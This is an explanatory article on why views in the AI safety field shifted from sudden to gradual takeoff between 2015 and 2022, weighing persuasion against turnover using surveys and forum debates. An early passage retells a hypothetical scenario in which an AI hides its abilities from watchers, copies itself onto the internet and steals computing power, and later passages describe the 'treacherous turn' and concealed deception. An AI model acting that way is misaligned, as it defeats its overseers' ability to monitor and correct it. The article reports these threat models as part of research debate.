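# Selection effects in who joined and stayed in AI safety, 2015–2022

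## The move toward gradual takeoff and two explanations of it

AI safety is a research field that aims to prevent advanced artificial intelligence (AI) from causing a catastrophe. Some researchers do technical work on making AI systems behave as their designers intend, and others study how companies and governments should manage the technology. The field grew several-fold between 2015 and 2022. Over roughly the same years, the view that AI would jump suddenly from human-level ability to far beyond it lost ground to the view that the change would take years.

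The average view in a field can shift through persuasion, when people already in the field change their views, or through turnover, when the people who join or leave hold different views from those who stay. In a hypothetical field of 100 researchers, 30 expect a gradual takeoff. If 200 newcomers arrive and 160 of them expect it too, the share rises from 30% to 63% without anyone changing their mind. An outsider who sees only the rise might mistake it for persuasion.

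### Sudden and gradual takeoff

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. A sudden takeoff lasts days to months, and one system may pull far ahead of the rest. A gradual takeoff lasts years, and weaker systems transform the economy first.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, sketched a sudden takeoff in the chat transcript Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021). In his scenario, a company uses an AI system internally on a dozen experiments, some of which involve building smaller AI systems. The company then sets the next version to work on itself, which produces a system much better at redesigning AI. The excited staff give it ten times the computing power and debate whether to tell anyone outside. The resulting system is general enough to work out that humans are watching, so it hides its abilities, builds a copy of itself elsewhere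 on the internet, steals computing power and reaches superhuman ability there. Yudkowsky stressed that this was one possible route among several. He thought the world economy would most likely keep growing at about 5% a year until everyone suddenly died.

Tom Davidson's report on takeoff speeds for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, projected a gradual takeoff. It begins with companies using AI systems that can do a fifth of all human jobs, weighted by economic value. About three years later, AI systems can do all of the jobs, and significantly superhuman systems follow within another year. The blog post *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares this path to skiing down Mount Everest, a continuous descent that is still fast and terrifying.

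Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky's opponent in the 2021 chat and a leading advocate of the gradual view, had proposed a test in 2018. He called takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within one year. An economy growing at 3% a year doubles in about 23 years. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%. The test is therefore whether the world goes through several years of growth far above today's before growth becomes explosive. Yudkowsky accepted the test, provided that an AI consuming the solar system over a few days counted as a one-year doubling, and was confident that no four-year doubling would come first.

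People's views on takeoff are hard to compare over time because they have used the same terms differently. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to *Superintelligence* (2014), the book's author, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, called a takeoff slow if it lasted decades or centuries, moderate if it lasted months or years, and fast if it lasted minutes to days. A takeoff of three or four years is therefore moderate in Bostrom's terms and slow in Christiano's, so a researcher could have switched labels without changing their expectations. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, adds that the criteria for whether a takeoff has occurred are generally ambiguous.

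Timelines are beliefs about when advanced AI will arrive. Someone who expects it in five years or in fifty can expect either kind of takeoff, but beliefs about timelines and takeoff can still affect each other. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues that a gradual takeoff is more likely if advanced AI comes soon, because the few companies now at the frontier can coordinate more easily than a larger number could later. Under Christiano's test, however, a short timeline makes a gradual takeoff less likely because it leaves little time for a four-year doubling.

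Views on takeoff are also separate from views on how likely catastrophe is. A pessimist here means someone who thinks an AI catastrophe is likely, whatever their view of takeoff. Christiano expected a gradual takeoff and still saw serious risk. In his account, human values gradually lose their influence over the future unless researchers learn to give AI systems the right goals before the economy depends on them. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he also gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

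### The organisations

Much of the argument took place among people at a few organisations:

- The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded and which *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) describes as historically influential, is a nonprofit associated with agent foundations, mathematical research on idealised reasoning agents.
- The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was Bostrom's research institute at Oxford University.
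- The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) is a research group at the University of California, Berkeley, under the computer scientist Stuart Russell.
- OpenAI is the San Francisco company behind the GPT language models, and Christiano worked there on alignment, the problem of giving AI systems the goals their designers intend.
- DeepMind is Google's AI laboratory, with headquarters in London and a safety team of its own.
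- Anthropic is an AI company that former OpenAI employees founded in 2021.
- Open Philanthropy, Davidson's employer, was a major funder of AI safety work.

### How the published arguments changed

Tom Adamczewski's *A shift in arguments for AI risk* (2019), which he wrote while at FHI, is the fullest published account of the change. According to Adamczewski, Bostrom's argument in *Superintelligence* treated alignment as the main source of danger, assumed that superhuman AI would probably emerge through a jump in one system's abilities, and concluded that an existential catastrophe (one that ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects) was a likely outcome.

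According to Adamczewski, three steps in Bostrom's reasoning depend on the jump. The first is that a single AI system could gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to let it dominate the world. This requires the leading system to be far ahead of the next best, and under gradual progress rivals are probably close behind. The second is that developers cannot solve alignment by trial and error, which holds only if they don't have a long series of weaker systems whose failures they could study. The third is the "treacherous turn", in which an AI system behaves well while it is weak and turns on its makers once it is strong enough to win. If progress were gradual, people would presumably see less capable systems attempt a deception and fail.

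Christiano and Katja Grace, the founder of AI Impacts, dropped the assumption of a sudden jump in AI ability but still saw the alignment problem as the source of danger. Their argument requires a gap in ability between AI systems and humans, which can open slowly, but not a gap between one AI system and all the others. Adamczewski thought that the two appeared to take no position on whether the resulting harm would be existential. Other writers dropped the alignment problem as well, and pointed to deliberate misuse of AI, a greater chance of war between great powers, and competition that erodes human values. Adamczewski noted that all these newer arguments had been developed in less detail than Bostrom's, and that it was often unclear which of them motivated people in the field. He was studying the published case for working on AI, where a new argument can become prominent because established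 researchers adopt it or because newcomers write it down.

Christiano's 2018 post, *Takeoff Speeds*, made the longest case for gradual takeoff. He published it on his blog on 24 February. *AI Takeoff* lists a post by Grace two days later on whether AI would see sudden progress, and comments by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's director, on 1 March. Christiano's basic argument was that a worse version of something is easier to build than a good one, and that a slightly worse version of a very powerful AI would have almost as large an effect on the world. The world should therefore feel large effects from AI before the most powerful systems exist. He thought the history of technology mostly supported this, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

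Christiano thought the best counterargument to gradual takeoff was that humans came to dominate the planet and chimpanzees did not, although their brains are similar. He replied that evolution had never selected chimpanzees for usefulness at things like science, whereas engineers will optimise every generation of AI systems for usefulness, so the intermediate systems will be useful too. Yudkowsky rejected this reply in Yudkowsky and Christiano. He argued that a small change to an ape's brain produced an animal able to build nuclear plants, which indicates that some small changes in design bring very large gains in general ability, and AI developers may find one. He also denied that weaker systems would give useful warning. An AI system that could conceal 95% of what it was doing would expect to be caught and would do nothing, while one that could conceal everything would act, so developers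 would see only good behaviour until it was too late.

The evidence in this dispute, such as nuclear weapons and the evolution of apes, was as available to writers in 2005 as in 2018. Some readers also doubted the sudden view from the start. *Superintelligence 6* already includes the judgement that Bostrom's case for faster over slower takeoffs was weak. If opinion in the field moved after 2018, new evidence cannot fully explain the change.

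### The 2020 exchange

Ben Garfinkel, a research fellow at FHI, made this point in July 2020. The career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours (2020) had just released a long interview in which he explained why he no longer found the central argument of *Superintelligence* very compelling, though he still considered AI safety a high priority. He then took questions on the EA Forum, the discussion site of effective altruism. This movement tries to work out how to do the most good, and it supplied much of the field's staff and money. One reader asked whether the movement had prioritized AI risk because people deferred too much, or because nobody had examined the arguments properly.

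In *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*, Garfinkel recalled that a few years earlier, people in the part of the movement most concerned with the long-term future had felt that the risk was very high, that advanced AI would more likely than not come soon, and that it would probably arrive suddenly. He warned that his memory might be exaggerated and his experience unrepresentative. But he was "pretty confident" that average views had shifted over the previous three years, with less belief in sudden progress and very short timelines, and a wider range of concerns.

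Garfinkel did not think that new evidence could fully explain the shift. Many of the influential arguments for gradual progress could have appeared more than ten years earlier, and some had. The success of machine learning, in which systems learn from data instead of following hand-written rules, had made some people more optimistic, but machine learning had largely displaced the older methods by the time Bostrom's book came out. Garfinkel suspected that people had deferred too much and had tended to underestimate how uncertain and how optimistic prominent people were. He also mentioned that many people with less gloomy views had joined the community, though he did not consider that a very fundamental explanation.

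His reasoning leaves much room for persuasion. An argument can change someone's mind without new evidence if they have not heard it put clearly before. Elsewhere in the discussion, Garfinkel described Christiano's post as pretty influential in this way. He saw no clear reason why Christiano could not have written it in the mid-2000s.

Max Daniel, a participant in the same discussion, attributed the change mainly to newcomers. Garfinkel's description mostly did not match his experience, and he dated any shift earlier than Garfinkel did. Most people he could think of who had a considered view in 2017 on takeoff, timelines or the probability of doom still held roughly the same view, as did he. His impression was that a younger generation had since arrived, who tended to have a background in machine learning and to agree more with Christiano than with MIRI. Some of them had become prominent,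 and he named Rohin Shah, Adam Gleave and Garfinkel himself. The mix of views among the field's perceived leaders had therefore changed. He called this arguably a largely sociological matter, because machine learning was succeeding and so more people had trained in it.

Shah, who had come to AI safety through CHAI, wrote that his experience was closer to Garfinkel's, but he disputed the facts about people's academic training. He had been a doctoral student in programming languages before CHAI. Gleave, as far as Shah remembered, had worked on distributed systems. Garfinkel was in international relations, and Christiano's doctorate was in theoretical computer science. Shah suspected that they all chose to work with machine learning because they disagreed with MIRI's approach and expected the alternative to achieve more. He objected to the story he sometimes heard that people who like mathematics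 join MIRI, people who like machine learning join CHAI, OpenAI or DeepMind, and their tastes explain the disagreement.

Daniel conceded the point for Shah, Gleave and Christiano and edited his comment. He still had the impression that more people with machine-learning backgrounds were arriving, but granted that he had overstated the effect. He was himself a counterexample, having trained in pure mathematics and long doubted the value of agent foundations. He also quoted the economist Robin Hanson, who had debated Yudkowsky on the subject years before. Hanson remembered a worry that a small team's software would explode into superintelligence over a weekend, and now mostly heard worries about local failures to control AI systems in a competitive world with many of them. Daniel took this as a sign of some change, but not as evidence of whether people had changed their minds or the field's membership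 had changed.

Shah's correction undermines the explanation that newcomers disagreed with MIRI because of their earlier training, but it does not count against turnover. If he and the others already disagreed with MIRI when they chose their research, they are cases of self-selection, in which people choose a field, an employer or a research approach because of views they already hold. Their arrival could still shift the average. When AI Impacts interviewed Shah, it listed several differences between his views and MIRI's. Among them, he had less faith in crisp formal accounts of intelligence and in proofs of safety, and more faith that AI researchers would fix problems as they came up. A person could hold all of those opinions and still expect a sudden takeoff, so disagreement with MIRI's approach does not amount to belief in a gradual one.

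The exchange is weak evidence. Three people compared memories of their own circles, and none of them spoke for MIRI. They discussed the biographies of four researchers, including Shah, who was partly guessing at the motives of the other three.

### Stayers, joiners and leavers

Deciding between Garfinkel's account and Daniel's requires dividing the field into three groups. Stayers are in the field at both the start and the end of a period, joiners only at the end, and leavers only at the start. Persuasion appears as a change in the stayers' beliefs over the period. Joiners change the field's average view if their views differ from those of the people already there, and leavers change it if their views differ from those of the people who remain.

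Whether someone counts as a joiner or a stayer can depend on the dates chosen. Someone who entered in 2016 and changed their mind in 2018 is a joiner over 2015 to 2022 but a stayer over 2017 to 2020. Garfinkel is an example of this difficulty. Daniel counted him among the new generation, while Garfinkel counted himself among those who had become more sceptical over the previous two or three years.

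People can change employers without leaving the field. Christiano explained in his 2021 *AMA* that he left OpenAI to do more conceptual and theoretical work on alignment, and he remained in the field throughout. The boundaries of the field can also change while people's views and work stay the same. A commenter on Adamczewski's analysis pointed out that some people in 2010 surely thought misuse was the main risk from AI, and that by 2019 the community might simply have come to include them. A count that begins in 2015 would record such people as joiners, even if they had held the same opinion and done the same work for a decade.

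## Whose views, which belief, and how far they moved

How far the field moved toward expecting a gradual takeoff depends on whom one counts, how much weight each person gets and what question they answer. Suppose a field starts with 50 technical researchers, 20 of whom (40%) expect a gradual takeoff, and ends with 100, of whom 50 (50%) do. Its governance researchers grow from 10 to 100, and 80% of them expect a gradual takeoff at both dates. Counting both groups, the share expecting a gradual takeoff rises from 47% to 65%. Ten of the technical researchers are far more influential than the rest, and among them the share rises from 40% to 80%. If technical researchers put the chance of catastrophe at 30% when they expect a sudden takeoff and at 20% when they expect a gradual one, their average estimate falls only from 26% to 25%.

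| Measure | Start | End | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical researchers who expect a gradual takeoff, each counted once | 40% | 50% | +10 |
| The same, with half the total weight on the ten influential people | 40% | 63% | +23 |
| Technical and governance researchers who expect a gradual takeoff, each counted once | 47% | 65% | +18 |
| Average chance of catastrophe among technical researchers | 26% | 25% | −1 |

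Counting everyone once shows what a typical researcher believes, but weighting by influence is more useful for explaining what the field publishes, teaches and funds. Max Daniel had influence in mind when he said the mix of views among the field's perceived leaders had changed. Bergal (2020), in *Takeaways from safety by default interviews*, gives some evidence about prominent people. In 2019 she and her colleagues at AI Impacts interviewed Christiano, Shah, Gleave, Hanson and the computer scientist Ernest Davis, and all five seemed to reject a sudden jump. But the interviewers had sought out people relatively optimistic about safety, so the interviews cannot show how common the gradual view was among leaders. Weighting by influence also allows a third explanation for a shift, besides persuasion and turnover. The weighted average can move even if nobody joins, leaves or changes their mind,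 because readers can start following different people.

Governance researchers belong in the count if the field means everyone who works mainly on preventing an AI catastrophe. In the example, including them nearly doubles the shift, even though their views never change, because their share of the field grows from a sixth to a half.

### Bensinger's 2021 survey

Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, surveyed several of the main organisations about the risk from AI between 3 and 26 May 2021. The survey reached about 117 people, and 44 replied (Bensinger 2021, *"Existential risk from AI" survey results*). He wrote directly to MIRI's research team and to people who had recently left OpenAI. Representatives at OpenAI, FHI, DeepMind, CHAI and Open Philanthropy passed the survey on to colleagues who worked, or had worked, on long-term AI topics.

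He asked two questions about how likely the future was to be drastically less valuable than it could have been. In the first, the cause was humanity not doing enough technical safety research, and in the second, it was AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended. The median answers were 20% and 30%, and the means were about 30% and 40%. Among the respondents who left comments, answers to the first question ranged from 1.9% to 98%.

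In 2017, after a discussion with a researcher outside MIRI, Bensinger guessed that at least 80% of the safety researchers at MIRI, FHI, CHAI, OpenAI and DeepMind would assign a probability above 10% to a risk much like the one in his first question. In 2021, 19 respondents named one of these employers and described themselves as technical or strategy researchers. Only 11 of the 19, or 58%, gave an answer above 10%.

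With only 19 people, the percentage is very imprecise. If they were a random sample, a 95% confidence interval would run from about 36% to 77% by the common Wilson method, and from about 34% to 80% by a more conservative exact method. The result therefore counts only narrowly against a true share of 80%. Among technical researchers alone, the count was 10 of 15, and the Wilson interval runs from 42% to 85%, which includes Bensinger's guess. The other four did only strategy or governance research, and only one of them answered above 10%. So whether the guess failed depends partly on whether governance researchers are counted.

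The 19 were not a random sample either. About 73 of the people Bensinger reached did not reply, and he warned that their views might have affected whether they replied. Roughly half of the 44 respondents put the first risk at 20% or higher. Among everyone he reached, the share could be anywhere from about 19%, if none of the nonrespondents would have answered that way, to about 81%, if all of them would have. No respondent named DeepMind as an employer, and the comparison with the 2017 guess leaves out the 17 who named no employer.

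Bensinger thought the gap between 80% and 58% partly reflected a change in the field since 2017, but he also took it as a reason to doubt his original claim. The second reading deserves a lot of weight, because the 80% was an impression he had in 2017 and the 58% came from a small survey.

Even a well-measured fall in estimated risk would be weak evidence that people had changed their views on takeoff. A person's overall estimate combines the risks they see in a sudden takeoff and a gradual one, weighted by how likely they think each is. Suppose someone puts the chance of catastrophe at 50% in a sudden takeoff and 15% in a gradual one. If their probability of a sudden takeoff drops from 70% to 30%, their overall estimate falls from about 40% to 26%. Someone who sees a 30% risk in both cases can change their mind about takeoff just as much and still give Bensinger the same answer. A third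 person may lower their estimate because they have become more hopeful about alignment research, without reconsidering takeoff.

Some researchers connect the two beliefs. Shah told Bergal's team that his main reason for optimism was that a gradual takeoff would let people fix problems as they came up. Others evidently stayed concerned after giving up the sudden scenario. In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, Hanson (2022) was "honestly puzzled" that so many experts seemed to reject Yudkowsky's extreme scenarios and still considered AI risk a terribly important project. A survey that measured only how much risk people saw would miss this group's change of view.

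### Where the field stood in 2016 and 2017

People who were around at the start of the period remember it differently. By Garfinkel's account in the 2020 exchange, the shift away from expecting a sudden takeoff came after mid-2017. He remembered that before then, it was even an open question whether to encourage people to do PhDs in machine learning, since AI might arrive before they graduated.

Daniel started talking to researchers in mid-2016. He remembered that MIRI's view and Christiano's were both in circulation by then, but neither was particularly prominent. By the summer of 2017 he was hearing a lot of talk, including from staff at key organisations, that something else had replaced the "Bostrom/Yudkowsky model of AI risk". At an AI strategy event around the end of that year, he did not find belief in a rapid takeoff especially common. He could not recall anyone seriously worrying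 that there was too little time for a doctorate. Shah did recall people worrying about this, and suggested that the difference might be between the San Francisco Bay Area and Europe. If so, Garfinkel and Daniel could both be right about the people they knew, and the field's overall starting point would depend on how many researchers worked in each place.

Hanson's blog posts are useful here because he wrote them at the time. In August 2017, his *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now* concluded from a brief search that "foom", a sudden takeoff by one small team's AI system, was still the main reason for society to worry about AI. Daniel heard that same summer that people had moved on. But Hanson was looking at the public case for AI risk, while Daniel was talking to insiders, who may change their minds well before anyone writes down why. A reply to Hanson in *Some disjunctive reasons for urgency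 on AI risk* named Christiano as a counterexample.

Two years later, Hanson told Bergal's team that more people seemed to have distanced themselves from the sudden scenario, and by 2022 he was puzzled by how many had. Because these remarks come from one observer, they are somewhat easier to compare than the memories of different people. They suggest that the public debate kept shifting after 2017, but Hanson was an outside critic and did not count how many people had distanced themselves.

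Matthew Barnett, a commenter who was sceptical of the main arguments for AI risk, cited an image from around the time *Superintelligence* came out as a sign that most people at FHI were already fairly optimistic. Bensinger similarly inferred from a photograph of FHI researchers' estimates that most of the institute's staff in 2014 would probably have put the chance of extinction from advanced AI below 10%. In 2017, after interviewing several researchers, 80,000 Hours estimated the risk of a serious catastrophe from machine intelligence within a century at between 1% and 10%. Bensinger objected that this was mainly the view of the organisation's own team, and guessed that year that at least 80% of researchers would give a figure above 10%.

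The field may therefore have been less gloomy at the start than Garfinkel remembered. If so, any later fall in pessimism was smaller too. None of these estimates measures what people thought about takeoff. Barnett believed that researchers had become still more optimistic since 2014, partly because more of them accepted a continuous takeoff.

### The test of timing

The dates matter because people who joined after a change cannot have caused it. Suppose the share of researchers who expect a gradual takeoff rose from 30% in 2015 to 50% in mid-2017 and 60% in 2022. Anyone who joined after mid-2017 can have contributed only to the last ten points. The first twenty must have come from persuasion, or from people joining or leaving, before then.

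This is a problem for Daniel's account. He attributed the change mainly to a younger generation, but he also recalled people saying in the summer of 2017 that the old model was gone. If they were right, the newcomers who caused the change must have arrived by then. Later arrivals could not have displaced a model that people had already abandoned, though they could still have changed who the field's best-known voices were, which is closer to what Daniel claimed.

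Timing also limits which arguments could have caused the shift. Christiano published *Takeoff Speeds* in February 2018, so the post cannot explain a shift that was over by 2017, though his earlier writing and conversations might. Daniel made this point himself. If Garfinkel's dates are right, the post and the newcomers are both possible causes, and we cannot distinguish between them by timing.

The test depends on the date being right, and the evidence for 2017 is one person's memory of what others were saying. Staff at a few organisations could also have said the old model had been abandoned while many researchers elsewhere still believed in it. A strict test would require knowing when the average view stopped changing, which nobody measured.

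### No repeated survey of takeoff views

No one appears to have surveyed people in AI safety with the same question about takeoff at two points, such as 2016 and 2021. Such a survey would do much to show whose views moved and how far. Bensinger described his survey as a one-off, and it had no question about takeoff.

The nearest equivalent covers the wider field of AI research. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) compared surveys from 2016, 2022 and 2023 of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or, for the 2023 survey, in a leading journal. Respondents had to imagine that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, then estimate the chance that AI vastly better than humans at all professions would exist two years and thirty years later. The median for two years was 10% in all three surveys, while the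 median for thirty years rose from 50% in 2016 to 60% in 2022 and 2023. The median chance of a dramatic acceleration in global technological progress within the same two years was 20% in each survey.

Opinion among AI researchers at large therefore hardly changed over the years in which the safety field supposedly moved. This makes turnover a little more plausible as an explanation. If the safety field had recruited at random from these researchers, most newcomers would have doubted a very rapid jump, and the field's average would have drifted toward gradual takeoff even though opinion among AI researchers stayed the same. But actual recruits chose to work on safety, so they may well have differed from their colleagues. Two years is also longer than the days or months of a sudden takeoff, and the respondents in 2016 and 2022 were not a fixed group, so their individual answers can't be compared.

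These surveys also had some safeguards that Bensinger's lacked. AI Impacts explains in its *FAQ* on the survey's methodology that it wrote individually to every author it could contact from a set of leading venues, kept the topic vague in the invitation, offered payment and sent many reminders. Bensinger's survey had "existential risk from AI" in its title. He acknowledged that his working at MIRI might have mattered, and that respondents might have known he thought the risk was high.

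### Missing and like-minded respondents

Whether MIRI's staff take part can change a survey's result considerably. When Bensinger later broke down the answers to his second question by employer, the mean was 80% for the five MIRI respondents and about 28% for the 22 who named another employer. The mean for all 27 is about 37%, so leaving out MIRI lowers the result by nine points even though nobody's opinion has changed. In an August 2020 survey, only one of the 43 people who named an employer worked at MIRI. That survey found a median risk of 10%, though its questions were different.

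Euan McLean interviewed 17 people for *Big Picture AI Safety* between March 2023 and February 2024, none of them from MIRI. He approached some of its staff, but they were unavailable. He considered their absence especially problematic because many of his interviewees criticised MIRI. Since MIRI researchers generally expected a fast takeoff, their absence probably makes that view look rarer than it was. Even so, four interviewees thought a takeoff within months, days or hours was likely, and one thought it unlikely. The other twelve did not necessarily expect a gradual takeoff, because McLean did not cover every topic in every interview. Comparing his "four out of 17" with a figure from 2016 would therefore not reliably show whether views had changed.

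The results of surveys at an event also depend on who was invited. In February 2026, the organisers of a meeting on existential risk polled the invited leaders and thinkers and published answers from 59 of them. One critic objected that the organisers had chosen people partly because they shared a cluster of views, and had given them memos by central figures in that cluster. He also objected that the organisers had then presented the results as what leaders in AI safety think. He guessed that the cluster represented about 30% of thinking on the subject. An organiser accepted that the event selected for concern about existential risk, but doubted that the memos had much influence, since many attendees had probably answered before reading them. If someone had polled such meetings in 2016 and 2021, the difference between the results would have reflected changes in the guest list as well as in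 the field.

### How researchers misjudge one another

Much of the evidence for a shift consists of people's impressions of what others believe, and those impressions can be wrong. The company AE Studio tested the accuracy of such impressions in early 2024 by surveying about 125 alignment researchers, most of whom it recruited through posts on two online forums. According to its *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, respondents rated their own agreement with various statements and then predicted how the community would answer. Most did not expect human-level AI within five years, but they predicted that their colleagues did. They also underestimated how hopeful their colleagues were about making progress on alignment, and overestimated how inclined they were to see safety work and AI capabilities work as incompatible. They accurately predicted which research directions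 their colleagues found promising.

AE Studio did not report a finding on takeoff, and roughly 60% of its alignment respondents had been in the field for less than two years. Similar mistakes in earlier years could still have made the shift look larger than it was. For example, half the field might already have expected a gradual takeoff in 2016 while most people thought only 30% did. If the true share then rose to 60% and people learned to estimate it correctly, they would remember a 30-point rise when the real one was 10 points. In 2020, Garfinkel suspected an error of this kind.

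People can also underestimate how high others put the risk. Before seeing Bensinger's results, a reader in *Predict responses to the "existential risk from AI" survey* guessed that MIRI's staff would put the risk at about 50% on average, well below the 80% that its five respondents gave on the second question. Another person discussing those results recalled feeling uneasy about answering 65% in an earlier survey, because they expected reputable colleagues to say 10%. If such unease grows or fades over the years, people's stated views can change while their actual views stay the same.

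Even Shah and Gleave, both prominent researchers, told Bergal's team in 2019 that they understood other people's views less well than they would like. Shah said that MIRI "still apparently" believed in a fast takeoff, but that he had no clear picture of why.

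## Researchers who stayed: did they change their minds?

Researchers often misjudge what their colleagues believe, so what they say about their own views is better evidence of persuasion than what they say about others'. The closest thing to a count of those who changed their minds comes from Clarke, Carlier and Schuett's *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021). They surveyed AI safety and governance researchers in August 2020, and 69% said they had come to see the best-known sudden-takeoff scenario as less likely since their first year in the field.

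### The August 2020 survey

Clarke and colleagues wrote to 135 prominent researchers, and 75 of them (56%) replied. Some of the 135 were independent, and the rest worked at organisations including MIRI, FHI, CHAI, Open Philanthropy and AI Impacts. The twelve organisations named do not include OpenAI or DeepMind.

Respondents had to suppose that AI had led to an existential catastrophe, and then estimate the probability of each of five scenarios:

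- **"Superintelligence":** A single AI system with goals hostile to humanity quickly becomes able to dominate the world, and the future contains very little that people value.
- **Influence-seeking:** Developers accidentally train many AI systems to seek influence. Once these systems are capable enough they fail catastrophically, and humans die out or permanently lose all influence over the future.
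- **Easy-to-measure goals:** AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure in place of the ones people care about, and humanity permanently loses some of its influence.
- **War:** Developments in AI contribute to a war between humans that causes the catastrophe.
- **Misuse:** Someone deliberately uses AI in a way that causes the catastrophe, outside such a war.

The median probability for each of the five scenarios was between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "other scenarios" was 20%. Individual answers varied widely. For every scenario, at least one respondent gave a probability of 70% or higher, but 64% of respondents gave a probability of 10% or less to at least three scenarios. The middle half of the answers for the "Superintelligence" scenario ran from 5% to 20%. Respondents' median confidence in their estimates was low, at 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

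Some of the disagreement was related to people's jobs. *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, a blog post on the unpublished full results, reports that people in government and policy work worried more about war and misuse, while technical people worried more about AI systems optimising for the wrong thing. The difference was roughly 15% against 10%. If the field recruited more governance researchers, the share of the risk assigned to the "Superintelligence" scenario would therefore fall somewhat, even if nobody changed their mind.

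### What the 69% can show

If all 75 respondents answered the question about their first year, about 52 of them had lowered their estimate. But Clarke and colleagues pointed out that respondents might have found a fast takeoff as plausible as before and come to think that other catastrophes would happen first.

This effect can be large when people divide the probability of a catastrophe among its possible causes. Suppose a researcher in 2014 sees a 6% chance of a sudden takeover by one AI system and a 4% chance of all other AI catastrophes. If a catastrophe happens, there is a 60% chance that it was a sudden takeover. By 2020 she has read about several other dangers and puts the chance of all other AI catastrophes at 14%. She still sees a 6% chance of a sudden takeover, but its share of the risk has fallen to 30%. Most of the alternatives in the survey had become prominent only in the previous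 four years or so, so many respondents' estimates may have shifted in a similar way.

The scenario also combines several claims, so someone might lower their estimate of its probability without changing their mind about how fast AI will improve. For example, they might now expect several companies to have equally advanced systems, or think developers are less likely to build a hostile one.

Researchers may also misremember their earlier views. Garfinkel, who in 2020 described a shift in the whole community, admitted that he was "a bit fuzzy" on what his own earlier views had been. In *What just happened?* (2026), Richard Ngo, a researcher who worked at OpenAI, gives an example from a different dispute. He reread an old post about the field's reluctance to criticise AI companies and was horrified to find that he had voted strongly against the post. He could only guess at his reason. The website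 had recorded his vote, but respondents in 2020 usually had no record of their first-year estimates.

Random forgetting is unlikely to explain a figure as high as 69%. If nobody's view had changed and everyone misremembered their old estimate at random, about half would report a fall, and the chance of 52 or more of the 75 doing so would be less than one in a thousand. A shared bias is harder to rule out. Researchers who had heard that the field used to believe in a sudden takeoff may have assumed that they once believed in it more strongly too.

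Using the first year as the baseline creates its own selection effect. People are most likely to join a field when its central argument has just impressed them, so their estimates may start unusually high and then fall. Suppose every newcomer starts with an estimate of 40%, drops to 20% in their second year and stays there. Everyone past their first year will truthfully report a fall, but the field's average will stay the same as long as newcomers make up a constant share of it.

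Some respondents may also have entered the field recently. The survey compared views about a year apart for someone who entered in 2019, and a decade apart for someone who entered in 2010. Anyone still in their first year had no earlier view to compare. If that was true of 15 of the 75, the 52 would make up 87% of the rest. The survey may therefore understate how many long-standing researchers had changed their estimates. It could instead overstate the number if most of those whose estimates fell joined after 2017 and so were not in the field in 2015.

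Another 60 researchers did not reply. Among all 135, the share who had lowered their estimate could be from 39%, if none of those 60 had, to 83%, if all had. The 135 did not include anyone who had left the field by 2020. If people who still expected a sudden takeoff were more likely to leave, the survey overstates how often people in the original field changed their minds.

The published summary does not include the size of the decreases or the number of the other 23 respondents who raised their estimates. If 52 people had lowered their estimates by 10 points and 23 had raised theirs by 20, the average would have dropped by less than one point. The 69% is therefore fairly good evidence that many individuals reconsidered the "Superintelligence" scenario, but weak evidence of how far they moved toward expecting a gradual takeoff.

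### What people wrote about their own views

Statements made at the time depend less on memory. Christiano's 2018 post drew many replies on LessWrong, an online forum where much of the debate about AI risk took place. One reader reported that it made them lean more toward expecting a continuous takeoff. Before reading it, they had not noticed how little evolution had optimised chimpanzees for general intelligence. They had also assumed that people who expected a slow takeoff underestimated how capable AI could become, and the post persuaded them that a gradual path could bring more change, and sooner.

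A second reader, by contrast, came away believing Christiano's position less. They already knew his basic view and had expected a post with so much work behind it to be more convincing, so they counted its failure to persuade them as evidence against the position. The post also led them to good arguments for a fast takeoff that they had not fully considered. Christiano replied that this was to be expected, because people who already know someone's views should move away from them about half the time when they hear the arguments.

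His reply matters for the argument about timing because people who knew Christiano's views before 2018 could have already adjusted to them, in which case the post would have had little effect on their average view. The post should have most affected people who had misunderstood the gradual view, as the first reader had. Both readers evidently knew the debate before 2018, but neither said whether they worked on AI safety.

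MIRI's staff did not change their minds. Before Yudkowsky had replied at length to Christiano's post, Bensinger commented that the lack of a substantive reply did not mean that Yudkowsky, Soares and others at MIRI now agreed with Christiano. He explained that their views had many parts and that writing them up would take time away from other work.

In the 2020 exchange, Garfinkel was among those who had changed their minds, and he attributed much of the wider shift to arguments for gradual progress. Daniel wrote that his views had become more nuanced but his conclusions had stayed much the same.

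Another forum contributor, who had become interested in the subject around 2013, explained after the release of GPT-3 in 2020 why Christiano and Grace had not convinced them. They argued that the important date is when humanity loses its last chance to prevent a catastrophe, and that this could come before any burst of economic growth. They also expected advanced AI soon, which left little time for a gradual takeoff. GPT-1, GPT-2 and GPT-3 had appeared about a year apart, each much better than the last, and they thought that at that rate AI would quickly pass through the range of human ability. They accepted that a gradual takeoff was possible and deserved serious consideration.

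This contributor suspected that many others had changed their minds for poor reasons. They thought optimism had probably played a part, but less than the fact that Christiano kept publishing detailed posts after Bostrom and Yudkowsky had largely stopped arguing for their scenarios. Readers saw no rebuttal and assumed there was none. The contributor had planned a point-by-point reply to Christiano and Grace and regretted never writing it. If this explanation is right, people did change their minds, but that is only weak evidence of which side had the better arguments.

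Some statements give a researcher's view at one date, with no earlier view for comparison. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, from August 2019, Shah expected a gradual takeoff. He estimated a roughly 90% chance that advanced AI would not cause human extinction by working against people, even if those concerned about the long-term future did nothing more. The conversation does not show whether he had ever expected a sudden takeoff.

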